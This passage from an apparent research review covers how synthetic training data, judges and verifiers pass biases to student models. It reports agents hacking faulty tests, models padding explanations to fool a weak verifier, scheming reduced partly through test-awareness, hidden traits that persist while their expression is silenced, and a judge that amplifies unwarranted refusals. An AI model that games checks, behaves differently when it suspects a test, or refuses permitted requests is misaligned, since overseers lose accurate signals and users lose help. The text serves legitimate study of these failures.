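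Safety training uses this transfer on purpose. No answer key can settle whether a model should help with an ambiguous request, so developers write a policy and train the model to reason about it. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe a pipeline with these steps:

1. A reasoning model reads a request together with the relevant parts of the written safety policy, then writes a trace that refers to the policy and an answer.
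2. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the trace and answer, and the pipeline keeps those with high scores.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt.
4. The student trains on what is left, and learns to recall and apply the policy without reading it.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the judge scores the student's answers against the policy. At this stage the judge does not see the trace, because rewarding the trace might teach the student to write reasoning that merely looks good.

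The judge here is an informed critic, but a policy informs it less than an answer key would. A key of 48 leaves nothing to interpret. A policy has to be applied to each request, and the student learns whatever application the writer and the judge jointly favour. Let $P$ be the policy, $\pi$ the writer's probability of producing trace $r$ and answer $y$ to request $x$, and $a$ the judge's probability of accepting them. The training data then follow the distribution

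$$q(r, y \mid x) \propto \pi(r, y \mid x, P)\; a(x, r, y, P)$$

and the student learns to imitate $q$ from $x$ alone.

Suppose the policy permits general information about medicines but forbids instructions for self-harm, and a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The writer answers in 60% of its attempts and refuses in 40%. The judge treats any mention of a dose as an instruction, so it accepts only 10% of the answers but 90% of the refusals. Refusals then make up 86% of the training data on this question (0.36 out of 0.42). Each one contains a fluent but incorrect explanation of why the policy requires a refusal, and the student is trained without the policy in its prompt, so it has no text to compare the explanation against.

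Neither more sampling nor reinforcement learning with the same judge can correct this. Correcting it requires outside information, such as labels for a set of borderline requests from the people who wrote the policy.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, introduces AIDSAFE, a method that divides the writing among several agents. One agent first works out what the user may want, stated or unstated, and the system drafts initial thoughts and a response. Other agents then take turns reviewing and extending the reasoning against the policies, until they agree it is complete or the budget runs out. Finally, a refiner removes thoughts that are repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies. In the terms used for mathematics pipelines, the deliberating agents are both critics and thinkers, and the refiner is a thinker that deletes parts of the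 reasoning.

Deliberation can catch a consideration that a single writer overlooked, though copies of one model may still share a misreading of the policy. The refiner may also delete a thought that conflicts with its reading of the policy, and then the student's training data won't show that another reading was possible.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 on a policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. Its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests rather than adopting the policy.

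Misalignment that comes from a bad teacher may be easy to undo. When Askin and colleagues took models they had misaligned and trained them with an aligned teacher on general prompts, the models returned almost to their original behaviour. They suggest that realigning the models was easier than misaligning them because the models had already had extensive safety training.

### Judges that favour their own students

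A developer who suspects a hidden bias will often ask another model to evaluate the student, and that model may share the bias. Models are known to prefer their own text, but a judge can also favour a student trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

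Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. A score of zero means the judges show no net favour towards their own students.

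With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% over two benchmarks. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% with the same student and 1.7% with a Qwen student, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. Li and colleagues then used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to test different degrees of relatedness between the judge and the model that wrote the data.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Average score |
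|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to pipelines that run for several rounds. The judge's preferences passed to one student, and then to another student through the data that the first one wrote.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, so this bias is subtler than a model recognising its own work. However, a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style seems to be a large part of the cause, since rewriting the answers to remove it cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

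The score measures disagreement between two judges and can't show which is right about an answer. It also comes from questions about general instructions. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, as expected, since wrong answers there are hard to overlook. The bias is therefore largest where a critic's opinion is the only check. Li and colleagues got the largest improvement by calibrating the judge on a separate set of human-labelled examples, which reduced a related measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

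### Cheating prompted by an instruction

All of these biases reach the student through training, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating that requires no training. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code to satisfy the test.

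When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of whether each teammate's code had been accepted or rejected in the previous round. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated (133 of 408). Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions telling agents that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the tests they can see. When single agents with an empty record received the same sentence, 44% cheated (30 of 68).

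Nobody trained a student on these agents' work, so the figures don't show what a student would learn from it. They are still relevant to writing prompts, because telling the solver how the pipeline will filter its work may change what the solver tries to do. The filter will catch some of the resulting hacks, but the perfect-labels experiment suggests that the reasoning left in the honest solutions can still teach a student to consider hacking.

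### What happens over many rounds

Students often become the next solvers or critics, so a bias may pass through the same filter repeatedly. Without any filter, repeatedly training on a model's own output tends to reduce the variety of that output. If one trace in 1,000 uses an unusual method, a sample of 1,000 traces has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of not including it. A student trained on that sample may never use the method, and then no later student can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline model collapse. Adding real data in each round can prevent it.

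Hidden traits also seem to fade, though slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and built three chains of ten students. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained on number sequences from the previous student. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers after one round and 21.1% after ten. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

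The students retained more of the trait than their answers showed. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding a tenth student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested these students only without that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The researchers chose the teachers for two of the three chains because most of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

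Nothing in those chains favoured owls, because the filter accepted any well-formed list of numbers. A verifier with preferences can change the outcome completely.

### When verification helps and when it takes over

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier has to be to prevent decline. In their simplest theoretical case, a student learns to sort items into two classes from an unlimited supply of synthetic labels, of which a share $p$ are wrong. The verifier keeps right labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. If the errors are random, the student learns the correct rule whenever right labels outnumber wrong ones after the selection:

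$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$$

If 60% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that keeps 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones is good enough, because the right labels it keeps (36% of the original set) outnumber the wrong ones (30%). So even quite a poor verifier can rescue the data, but only if the errors are random.

Language models also make systematic errors, and some of these will look right to the verifier. Imagine that 60% of a solver's traces are right, 30% contain random errors and 10% contain an error that the verifier shares. The verifier accepts 80% of the right traces, 10% of those with random errors and 95% of those with the shared error. If each student reproduces the mixture it trained on and the verifier never changes, the mixture develops like this:

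| Rounds of filtering and training | Right | Random errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| 20 | 16% | 0% | 84% |

The verifier improves the data at first because there are many random errors to remove. After that, it mainly selects for the shared error. This shift happens early here because the verifier accepts that error more often than the correct answer. If it accepted both equally often, their ratio would stay the same, and if it accepted the error less often, the error would eventually disappear.

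Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive a similar pattern for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier keeps synthetic data that fits its assumptions about the answer. Early rounds improve the model's estimate, but with continued retraining it converges on the answer those assumptions imply. Unless the assumptions are exactly right, the early gains level off and may reverse.

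Preference leakage could make this worse in repeated pipelines. A critic that favours its own students' style would select for that style in each round, and a trait that fades in Vo and colleagues' neutral chains might then persist or grow. No experiment here has tested preference leakage over repeated rounds.

The developer can't see the turning point in the pipeline's own records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that during reinforcement learning, rewards can rise even as wrong answers that pass the verifier make up a growing share of the model's answers. It then considers a monitor that has every prompt, response and verdict and all the model's parameters, but no other information about correctness. Many different assignments of right and wrong would have produced the same record, so the monitor can't distinguish a run in which 90% of the accepted answers are right from one in which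 60% are, even with a more detailed log.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows such a gap in a small experiment. Models explained decisions by citing the input features responsible, and an exact checker could score every explanation. Training on the exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new cases. A weaker verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Models trained against it learned to pad their explanations, for example by citing eight features where three were enough. The explanations did not grow noticeably longer, so a length check would have missed the problem.

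Rewarding only the final outcome was safe but almost useless in this setting. The model received no signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and its true score drifted down to 0.714. Another kind of gap in the verifier did no harm, so an imperfect verifier doesn't always lead to hacking.

### SAGE and the limits of its anchor

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a loop that writes its own problems and tried to tie it to ground truth. It begins with 500 problems from four mathematics and programming datasets, each with a known answer or a set of tests. One model plays four roles:

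1. The Challenger reads an existing problem and writes a new one, together with an answer or tests for it.
2. The Critic scores the new problem for quality. The problem joins the pool if it scores at least 0.7 and its answer or tests have a valid form, which for code means that the tests run.
3. The Planner writes a plan for a problem from the pool. The Critic scores the plan, and the Solver receives it if the score is at least 0.3.
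4. The Solver answers, and a program checks the answer against the stored reference or runs the tests.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model with a separate reward for each role.

The Solver's reward gives the program most of the say:

$$r_s = 0.2\,s_p + 0.6\,s_{gt} + 0.2\,r_f$$

Here $s_p$ is the Critic's score for the plan (or 0 if the plan was unusable), $s_{gt}$ is the program's verdict and $r_f$ is a score for correct formatting. Each lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer can therefore score at most 0.4, and a right one scores at least 0.6. The Critic can't overrule the program on whether an answer is correct, so it can't take over the loop as a model judge might.

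However, the program is only as reliable as the reference it uses. References for the seed problems come from outside the loop, but the Challenger writes those for new problems, and the checks on them confirm only that they have a valid form, not that they are true. By step 250 the pool held 20,532 questions, so the 500 seeds made up at most 2.4% of it.

The Challenger's reward may favour false reference answers. The reward is the average of the Critic's quality score, a formatting score and a difficulty score, which is the share of the Solver's attempts that fail. Suppose a clear problem has a quality score of 0.8 and perfect formatting. If its reference answer is right and the Solver succeeds three times out of four, the Challenger receives (0.8 + 1 + 0.25)/3, or 0.68. If the reference answer is wrong and all the Solver's attempts are marked as failures, including correct ones, the Challenger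 receives (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.93. Peng and colleagues withhold the difficulty score from problems that the Critic rates below 0.7. This removes the incentive to write muddled questions, but it doesn't penalise a clear question with a false reference answer, because the Critic scores only the question.

The finished models' average scores over nine benchmarks improved modestly, from 40.4 to 42.0 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, from 47.6 to 50.1 for one with 7 billion, and from 55.7 to 55.9 for a newer one with 4 billion. Two benchmarks account for 85% of the 7-billion-parameter model's total gain. When the Critic was left untrained, the smallest model averaged 40.4, the same as its starting score.

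The smallest model's validation accuracy rose from 29.1% to a peak of 69.5% between training steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. The pool grew throughout, and faster from about step 120. Peng and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the model specialised too much in its own problems, and that the pool grew faster because a better Challenger was producing more questions of sufficient quality. False references could also have caused the decline, as could drift in the Critic's standards, since the Critic shares its parameters with the Challenger it scores. The published results don't distinguish these explanations. A developer could do so by having people or an independent solver check a few hundred of the new references from before and after the peak.

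Peng and colleagues took their main results from around step 100. They could choose that point because they measured accuracy on validation problems outside the pool. The loop's own measure of progress, the number of accepted questions, was still rising.
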